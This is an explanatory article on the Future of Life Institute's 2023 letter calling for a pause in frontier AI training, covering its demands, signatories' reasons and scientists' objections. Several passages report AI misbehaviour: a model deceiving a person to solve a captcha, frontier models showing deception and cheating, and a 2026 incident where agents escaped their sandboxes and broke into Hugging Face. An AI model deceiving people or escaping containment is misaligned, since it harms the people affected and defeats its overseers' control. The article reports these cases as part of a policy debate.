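# The March 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" Letter and How Scientists Responded

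## What the letter asked for and who wrote it

"Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter", known as the pause letter, is a public appeal dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Other scientists refused to sign, and several researchers whose work FLI had cited objected in public. Many people did only one of three things: agree that AI development had become dangerously fast, agree that a pause was the right remedy, or sign the letter.

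### FLI and the race after ChatGPT

Five people founded FLI in 2014, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, its president when the letter came out, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FLI's central concern is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. It had published open letters before this one. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists letters going back to 2015, on nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons as well as AI.

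GPT-4 is a large language model, trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and built its technology into the search engine Bing. According to WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, Google had held back its own powerful language models on ethical grounds but now rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announcing that "a race starts today". OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on FLI's letter.

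### The text, from top to bottom

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is about two pages long. It opens with the premise that AI systems able to compete with humans may pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could reliably understand or control. FLI cited a dozen works to support its claim about the risks, and some of their authors soon protested. It also cited press articles about Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, to show that the laboratories themselves acknowledged the danger.

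FLI then asked four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and falsehood? Should we automate every job, even the satisfying ones? Should we build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? FLI didn't answer them, but clearly implied that each answer was no, and added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

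These are quite different worries. Language models could already write propaganda in 2023, and critics of the letter count misinformation among "present harms", the damage that AI systems already do, along with discrimination and exploitative labour. The questions about replacement and loss of control concern machines that did not yet exist: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at almost any intellectual task, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Someone who worried about propaganda but not about replacement could still find a reason to sign. The phrase "existential risk" appears only in the letter's notes, in the titles of cited works.

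After the questions, FLI stated its general rule that developers should build powerful AI only when there is well-founded confidence that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. The bigger the possible effects, the stronger that confidence has to be. Under this rule, developers would have to show that a system is safe before they start building it, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous before anyone stops.

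FLI supported its call for a pause by quoting OpenAI's statement on AGI, which said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute". FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, the computation that produces a model. FLI was asking for more than OpenAI had suggested, because it wanted no growth at all beyond a fixed limit. OpenAI had spoken only of slower growth, so a company that had been doubling its compute every six months could have complied by doubling it once a year.

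The letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". The letter did not name these actors. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described them as "a very small pool". The letter also did not explain how an outsider could verify that a company's data centre was not running a forbidden training run, an omission that WIRED pointed out at once.

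The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but the words "at least" are easy to miss. In *FLI open letter*, a forum thread from the days of the release, one commenter declined to sign because signing seemed to promise that laboratories could find proof of safety within six months. When another replied that six months was only the minimum, the first conceded the point but still did not sign, out of distrust of governments. FLI wrote in its FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it set no condition for ending the pause. The closest thing to one is the letter's general rule about confidence, which, if taken seriously, implies a pause of no fixed length.

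FLI wrote that if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not say which governments should act or what legal powers they should use, and it did not define "quickly".

The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, but FLI's note on the phrase cites a weaker standard. It quotes the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which require that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". A product can meet that standard and still leave considerable reasonable doubt about its safety. The letter also asked researchers to focus on improving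 existing powerful systems, for instance by making them more accurate, more interpretable (so that people can see why a system produces what it does) and better aligned (so that it pursues what people intend).

The last block of demands concerned government. Developers should work with policymakers to bring in, at a minimum:

- new regulators dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power;
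- watermarking and provenance systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption AI would bring, especially to democracy.

A government could have adopted the whole list without a pause in training. FLI's argument for combining the two was that a pause would give society time. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt" and presented the pause as a chance to design the institutions. On 12 April FLI followed up with policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

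FLI wrote that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", although people often describe the letter as a call to stop AI. The letter did not propose a permanent ban, ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 or ChatGPT, or ask anyone to stop using them. Under its proposal, companies could keep training weaker models and improving and selling their existing products.

The letter cites human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents. The FAQ gives a better parallel from the 1970s, when scientists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, agreed on rules for resuming them. FLI had roughly the same thing in mind, a temporary stop on a narrow class of experiments, although the people who stopped in the 1970s were scientists, not companies in a commercial race.

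### The trouble with "more powerful than GPT-4"

FLI did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", the comparison on which its demand rests. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who co-wrote one of the papers the letter cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. FLI more or less admitted this in its FAQ, where one of the questions it put to itself includes the words "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means".

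FLI's FAQ is not quite consistent about which models the pause would cover. At the top, FLI described them as "larger" than GPT-4, which refers to size. Further down, it wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy" for a model's power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". It gave no number for that threshold.

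One large advantage of training compute as a measure is that a company can calculate it before a run begins. A rule against training has to apply at that point, when nobody can yet test how capable the model will be. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took. If the limit was GPT-4's own total, a competitor could not have told whether its next run would exceed it.

The other weakness of using compute as the measure is that better methods get more performance from the same amount of it. GPT-4's training compute is undisclosed, so this example counts it as 100 units and sets the limit there. If a laboratory finds a method that reaches any given level of performance with half the operations, it can match GPT-4 with 50 units. If it uses 90, it gets what would have taken 90 × 2 = 180 units by the old method. The resulting model is more powerful than GPT-4, though the run stayed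 10% under the limit. Conversely, a laboratory that gets only 70% as much from each operation as GPT-4's training did could use 120 units, exceed the limit, and still produce a weaker model than GPT-4, equivalent to 120 × 0.7 = 84 units.

How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts. If methods improve fast enough to halve the compute required every year, a laboratory just below the limit gains a factor of about 1.4 in effective compute over six months and a factor of 8 over three years. A fixed compute limit is therefore a tolerable stand-in for power only during a short pause, unless someone keeps lowering it. Whoever lowered it would need to know how efficient each company's methods were, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep that secret.

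### Who drafted it, and who paid

FLI's staff wrote the letter. According to the FAQ, they consulted AI experts such as Bengio and Russell, and the heads of several non-governmental organisations working on AI. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Struckman and Kupiec report that FLI had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. Those people could only sign or decline the finished text, so a signature alone is weak evidence that the signer agreed with any particular sentence. FLI acknowledged that not all signatories "agree with us a hundred percent".

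An earlier draft of the letter applied the pause to systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", a phrase that was removed late on. OpenAI told WIRED that it was not training GPT-5. If the phrase had stayed, FLI would have been asking one company to halt a particular training run, but the final letter named no run that anyone was known to be carrying out.

Because Musk had funded FLI, some readers suspected that he was using it to slow OpenAI, a competitor he had co-founded and left on poor terms in 2018. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, Galef (2015) announced the gift that launched FLI's research grants. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave another €3,531,696 in 2021, which made it FLI's largest listed donor.

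The listing is misleading, though. In the same year, the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, and the Musk Foundation's contribution was well under 1% of that. FLI's *Frequently asked questions* state that the institute's operating budget comes from the endowment Buterin created, and that Tallinn, who sits on the board, is the only donor with a role in its decisions. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor and later corrected this to "a major" one. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Tegmark is an interested party, but his account is consistent with FLI's finances, since by 2023 FLI did not need Musk's money to operate.

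### False signatures and an unsettled count

FLI had sent the letter out under embargo. Someone shared it early on social media, while the signature form was open and before FLI was ready to check who was signing. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that the list had also included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

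Xi's name was an obvious joke, but LeCun's did more harm because it was believable. A commenter on *FLI open letter* who had helped run an earlier petition said its organisers had read every name before adding it, whereas FLI had let names appear and deleted the bad ones afterwards. FLI then stopped adding names to the public list while its checks caught up, and announced that it had directly verified the signatures near the top.

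This episode may be why nobody can say with confidence how many people signed. Fortune (2023) and other outlets published counts in the first week. The Future of Life Institute's running total appears in a May 2023 PDF of its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and on the live page three years later. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* preserves a copy of the page from early 2026.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
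|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,100 | Fortune |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | Future of Life Institute (PDF) |
| Mid-2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Longterm Wiki |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute (live page) |

The two figures for 31 March probably count different things. FLI said in a notice, which Gorrell reproduced, that it was still collecting signatures and had only paused displaying them. So Reuters probably counted the names displayed, while FLI's newsletter gave the number submitted. The 50,000 might also be a count of submissions, made before FLI removed fakes and duplicates. But Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote their paper for an MIT course, give no source for the number, and FLI seems never to have confirmed or explained it. There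 is also no published explanation for why the total fell by almost 1,900 between February and August 2026.

Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute reported "more than 30,000" signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

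## Why Bengio, Russell, Marcus and other scientists signed

The best-known scientists who signed the pause letter had different reasons, which each explained publicly within weeks. Yoshua Bengio worried mostly about people misusing AI, Stuart Russell about machines that nobody understands, and Gary Marcus about unreliable software being used by too many people.

### Bengio: from misuse to loss of control

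Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and did some of the research on neural networks that made ChatGPT possible. Soon after signing, he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He changed his mind because of an "unexpected acceleration". Machines could now converse with people and pass for human, which is roughly what the Turing test measures. ChatGPT had also intensified competition between companies, and he feared that they would abandon a decade of fairly open science in the rush.

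Bengio said the likely danger was that people with bad intentions, or people who didn't understand what they were doing, would use these systems harmfully, for example to manipulate public opinion. He also feared that powerful AI would concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries, harming democracy, global security and even markets. He thought it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous and threaten humanity. His post did mention AI that causes harm against its programmers' wishes, but as a longer-term risk that was harder to predict.

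Bengio had only a "slim" hope that the companies would slow down. He signed to alert the public and start a debate. He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because without it the least cautious competitor gets ahead. He proposed two measures that were not on the letter's list: public money for AI in neglected areas such as health and climate, and an international agreement modelled on nuclear arms control.

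Bengio explained his change of mind more fully later in 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and followed its argument about losing control of superhuman machines, but he still believed that AI research was on a good path. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its mistakes did. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

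In this second post, Bengio gives loss of control much more weight, partly for a technical reason. Anyone can redirect a finished model for little money, either with new instructions or with fine-tuning, which is short extra training on chosen examples. A program called AutoGPT had just shown that the same methods could turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that sets its own sub-goals and acts on the internet to reach them. A careless or malicious person could therefore create the autonomous system that Bengio had treated as a distant problem. Bengio says he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

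Bengio did not claim to know that catastrophe was coming. He drew on a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard to argue for acting without such knowledge. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argued that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers should behave like Szilard.

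By 2025, Bengio had built his research around the risks of AI. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he warned of deception and self-preservation in AI agents. He proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and which could act as a guardrail on agents. In June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with $30 million in funding according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. That September, he told the Security Council that AI could surpass humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to a United Nations meeting record.

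Bengio has since become more hopeful about the technology but more alarmed by events. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, with no idea how anyone could fix the problem, and that LawZero's work had given him confidence in a way forward. But he also told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several dangers had been theoretical until that year, when frontier models began to show early signs of deception and cheating. Then in July a swarm of AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) described the recent cybersecurity incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI.

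Bengio's case for slowing down has barely changed. In 2023 he wrote that societies take time to adapt and laws take time to pass. In September 2026 he said, "Society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place" (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

Bengio's standard for acceptable risk has become stricter. In 2023 he wanted to weigh every risk by its size and probability, but in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an October appeal to laboratory staff, he wrote that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, the new standard would rule out many technologies. He doubted that governments would regulate enough in time, so he asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. The appeal was also a recruitment pitch for LawZero, which was looking for such people and had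 just received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany.

### Russell: the question nobody could answer

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had worked out his concerns about controlling AI before the letter appeared. He set out the case for signing in a *Guardian* article on 2 April 2023. *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a notice from his research centre, CHAI, summarises the article's conclusion that governments must step in if the big technology companies refuse to see the risks.

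Struckman and Kupiec report that Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed internal goals of its own and was using them to choose its outputs. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." They call Bubeck a senior OpenAI employee, but he worked at Microsoft. His answer is slightly less damning because he had not built the system.

A program trained to predict text could develop something like goals, even though its developers don't write any into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the predictions improve, keeping whatever internal procedure predicts well. People wrote most of the training text, usually with some aim in mind, so a procedure that works somewhat like having aims could predict it well. Reading the outputs won't settle whether a model has goals, because a model with goals and one without could produce the same polite answer.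 Russell told CNN (2023) in May that we don't know whether these models reason or what goals they may have learned.

This is an argument from ignorance, and Russell presented it as one. He accepted that GPT-4's ability to form and carry out complex plans was limited, but added that it was hard to say the same of future releases. "We have no idea" is a reason to stop only if developers must first show that their systems are safe, as the letter's general rule required.

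The argument gives less support for setting the limit at GPT-4. Nobody understood how weaker models worked internally either, so ignorance alone would also be a reason not to train those. The argument needs the further premise that hidden goals matter much more in a system that can plan and act on them.

Russell never saw a pause as the whole remedy. CNN reports that he wanted to rebuild AI on a different foundation that would guarantee human control, though this would not stop malicious people from using the technology. He also worried that people would depend on AI and lose the incentive to learn. In a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum after GPT-4's release, he noted that Sam Altman did not see ever-larger language models as the route to AGI. If Altman was right, limiting the size of those models would not by itself have stopped the work Russell feared most.

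### Marcus: the danger of mediocre AI

Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who sold a machine learning company to Uber, was the exception among these scientists. He had long thought that language models would not lead to AGI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published a day before the letter's official release, he insisted that signing it had not changed this view. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI and saw no immediate prospect of machines that rapidly improve themselves.

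Marcus could sign because he separated two risks that people tend to conflate. AGI risk comes from superintelligent machines beyond our control. "Mediocre AI" risk, or MAI risk, comes from unreliable systems that are widely used and have access to many other systems. He argued that the amount of damage depends less on intelligence than on access, since someone of modest intelligence with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. OpenAI had recently observed a language model tricking a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. A company called Adept had also just raised $350 million to connect such models to practically any software.

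Marcus worried about large harms as well as small ones. He cited a Europol report on how criminals could use language models for fraud, impersonation and propaganda, and he thought terrorists with such tools might conceivably start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. He had no idea how likely this was. He also saw language models as a dress rehearsal, since he thought people who couldn't control current systems would probably do worse with more capable ones.

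A pause in training was an awkward remedy for this worry, because GPT-4 was already in wide use and the pause would have left the mediocre AI in place. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus called the letter "imperfect" and agreed with critics that it was full of hype, but he thought doing nothing was the most foolish option and complained that most critics had offered no alternative. In May, he explained in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that his endorsement had meant slowing down and doing the research that would make AI trustworthy and reliable. The call for research does address his worry. By then he was campaigning for an international agency for AI, a neutral non-profit that would look for both technical and political solutions.

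Marcus did not sign the one-sentence warning about extinction that scientists and executives published at the end of May, as Taipei Times (2023) reported. He mainly feared misinformation and crime, and the pause letter fit those concerns much better than the extinction warning did.

Marcus still wants a slowdown. In June he wrote on X that pausing "is a choice" and that tremendous harm would eventually follow if the frontier laboratories kept refusing (Marcus, 2026). But he doesn't trust the companies to propose one. According to The Executive Brief, he accused Anthropic, which had suggested a global pause, of wanting it both ways, and called the suggestion rhetoric that required no sacrifice and was timed for the company's stock market listing.

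### The early signatories: most expected no pause

Famous signers with blogs are not typical of everyone who signed. To find out what the others thought, Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions in response, and interviewed 21 people.

Their paper is student coursework, and the sample is small and self-selected. Nearly all the participants had signed, and only about a quarter of those contacted replied. Every interviewee approved how the paper represented them, which guards against misquotation but also let them present their motives more favorably. Some participants rated statements on a five-point scale, such as whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but the paper gives the results only as charts, without numbers. The paper can't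 establish what share of all signers held any view, but it can show that people signed for reasons a reader of the letter would not have guessed.

Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Hindsight may explain some of the pessimism, since most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already fairly clear that no pause was coming. It can't explain all of it, because Bengio had called the hope slim soon after he signed.

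The signatories wanted attention, and Struckman and Kupiec identify three audiences for it. The first was the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a race where none of them trusted the others to slow down. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, found this naive because he thought people who believe they have a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI wouldn't let some researchers get in the way.

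Others hoped to reach regulators. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Nearly everyone also hoped to reach the public. Joe Kwon, a researcher working on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been content with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates thought the letter was mistaken but signed it, partly because its famous names would get it noticed.

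The participants also shared an engineering complaint, that developers were testing AI systems on the public. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, pointed out that civil engineers don't test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. This objection doesn't require a belief in AGI, and it probably explains better than any doctrine about the far future why such a mixed group signed the letter.

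Vardi and James Koppel, a software researcher with a doctorate from MIT, signed for different reasons. Vardi said that "Doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger": better phishing emails, political polarisation, and the automation of white-collar jobs. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders admitted that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Koppel feared human extinction. He thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. He considered six months far too short, but he would do a lot to get one more person to take the risk seriously. The two were closer on policy than on the danger, because Vardi, too, raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

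## Why other scientists refused, and whether their criticisms hold

The scientists who did not sign disagreed with one another as much as the signers did. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng thought human-level AI was too distant to justify a pause. Several researchers who study the harm AI already does thought the letter warned of the wrong dangers. Geoffrey Hinton shared the fear of losing control of AI but didn't believe anyone would stop.

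### LeCun and Ng: decades too early

LeCun, then at Meta, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. On 7 April 2023, DeepLearning.AI, the online school Ng had founded, hosted a discussion between Ng and LeCun, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023).

In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, but he denied that it would happen soon. He thought language models made it seem closer than it was because people mistake fluency for intelligence. A person reading eight hours a day would need 22,000 years to get through the trillion or so words in a model's training data, yet a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun concluded that the models lacked something big that scaling them up would not supply. He compared trying to make a human-level machine safe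 before anyone had a blueprint for one to designing seatbelts before the car exists. Ng guessed that AGI might take 30 to 50 years, and couldn't see what a six-month pause would add over that time.

LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products, as they regulate drugs and aircraft, but not research. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for the region's intellectual decline. But in the same discussion he described GPT-4 and OpenAI's other releases as product development, not research, so he was willing to see the letter's main target regulated. His remaining disagreement with FLI was about timing. FLI wanted to act before training, while LeCun would wait until a product reached the public or a small trial revealed real harm.

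Ng rejected FLI's comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference. He argued that a virus could plausibly have escaped from a recombinant DNA experiment, whereas an AI could escape only if someone built AGI and it then outwitted billions of people, which he thought implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". Governments also cannot switch off a virus, but they could order companies to shut down their servers. If so, they could presumably stop a training run on those servers, which conflicts with his other complaint that nobody could implement a pause. Ng's real objection to a compulsory pause was that it would be bad innovation policy.

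LeCun did not expect a superhuman machine to turn against people. He argued that humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and that a machine would have no such drive unless its designers put one in. He thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would fail to give it good objectives. But Russell worried about goals that nobody had designed. LeCun was also counting on future systems with a different design, so his argument didn't apply to the kind of model FLI wanted to pause. A reader of the transcript added that a powerful system pursuing any goal hard enough could accidentally destroy what we value, without wanting to dominate anyone.

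### What became of the forecast

The "next few decades" have not passed, so nobody can judge the forecast itself yet, but some of the evidence for it now looks weak. In 2023 LeCun said that language models could not really plan and could only reproduce plans they had stored. In October 2026 he told a meeting in Seoul that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because both fields require a lot of planning.

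The Seoul remarks come from a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). In them, LeCun argued against "pacing", the current term for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, which need not mean stopping it. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. He added that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. In 2023, he had used the jet engine to argue that it was too early to discuss such safety measures.

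LeCun still thinks language models are a dead end. He has left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Ng hasn't changed his view either. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that he regards the extinction warnings as a publicity wave intended to shape regulation, and that he told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023.

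The July break-in at Hugging Face is a harder test of both men's arguments. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He blamed the "sandboxes", the closed environments that should have contained them, for being leaky and badly designed, and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right about the cause, but the agents got out without being AGI and without outwitting billions of people, which Ng had thought an escape would require. It is also not obvious how regulating finished products would have stopped agents that were supposed to stay inside a sandbox. LeCun also said that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, a criticism that would have supported FLI's letter.

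### Bender, Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor: the wrong dangers

FLI cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, among other works, to support its claim that human-competitive AI poses profound risks. A stochastic parrot is a language model that strings words together without understanding them, so the paper was an odd source for a claim about human-competitive AI.

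The four published a joint reply on 31 March. They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations and had already proposed some of them, such as provenance and watermarking systems. But according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations and steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, regulators should watch the companies and demand transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour.

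The reply also attributed FLI's priorities to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. Axbom (2023) quotes a passage associating FLI with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters, and that ignoring harms already under way "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Later that year, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna named some of those harms, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

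Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went through FLI's questions on 29 March in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They set a present harm against each speculative one:

- **Propaganda.** Writing disinformation is easy and spreading it is hard, they argued. The bigger problem is that people trust plausible mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.
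- **The end of all jobs.** AI companies had used artists' work without paying for it, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour.
- **Loss of control.** Users had already got chatbots to leak confidential information. Attackers could do far more damage once companies connected these assistants to personal data and working systems.

They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates what a technology can do and so helps the companies selling it. FLI had cited OpenAI's own paper to support its claim that AI was becoming human-competitive at general tasks, but good marks in human exams are weak evidence of usefulness in real work.

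Some of these contrasts are less sharp than they look. FLI asked about "propaganda and untruth", and people can spread untruths by accident, so CNET's errors fit the question quite well. Security risks and loss of control also overlap more now, since the Hugging Face break-in involved both.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought containment suited nuclear weapons better than AI, because language models were cheap and many people knew how to build them. A model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. But FLI's proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which only a few companies could train. The argument is stronger against a pause of many years than against one of six months.

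Their practical complaint holds up much better, because a pause in training would not have paid an artist, raised a worker's wage or fixed a chatbot already on sale. The critics wanted governments to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application. FLI's demands for auditing and legal liability were consistent with this approach.

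The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that it might be wrong about AGI but that AI was dangerous anyway. It cited a 2022 demonstration by researchers that a model built to generate medicines could generate biochemical weapons. This is a fair reason to regulate AI, but a weak one for pausing language models. FLI called present harms deeply concerning and "not mutually exclusive" with the other risks, and listed laws and regulatory efforts it had supported, including the EU's AI Act.

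When Bengio signed, he wrote that he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written about existential risk, and that damage to people alive today was much more tangible. So one could sign without being a longtermist. His example doesn't rebut the charge that FLI itself is longtermist, but FLI's philosophy doesn't determine whether its warning was correct.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

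Like the letter's other critics, Ng complained about distraction, although he wanted faster progress and they wanted tighter regulation. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) wrote that speculative fears distract from "the real and present risks", and thanked Bender and Narayanan for criticizing the letter. Techdirt reported that Narayanan accepted the long-term concerns as valid but objected that people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention. A *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today.

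Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public, registering their hypotheses in advance. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

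In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Depending on the study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about catastrophe should rate those harms lower.

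They didn't do so consistently. As intended, the catastrophe headlines raised AI's perceived capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also raised its perceived capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, the difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

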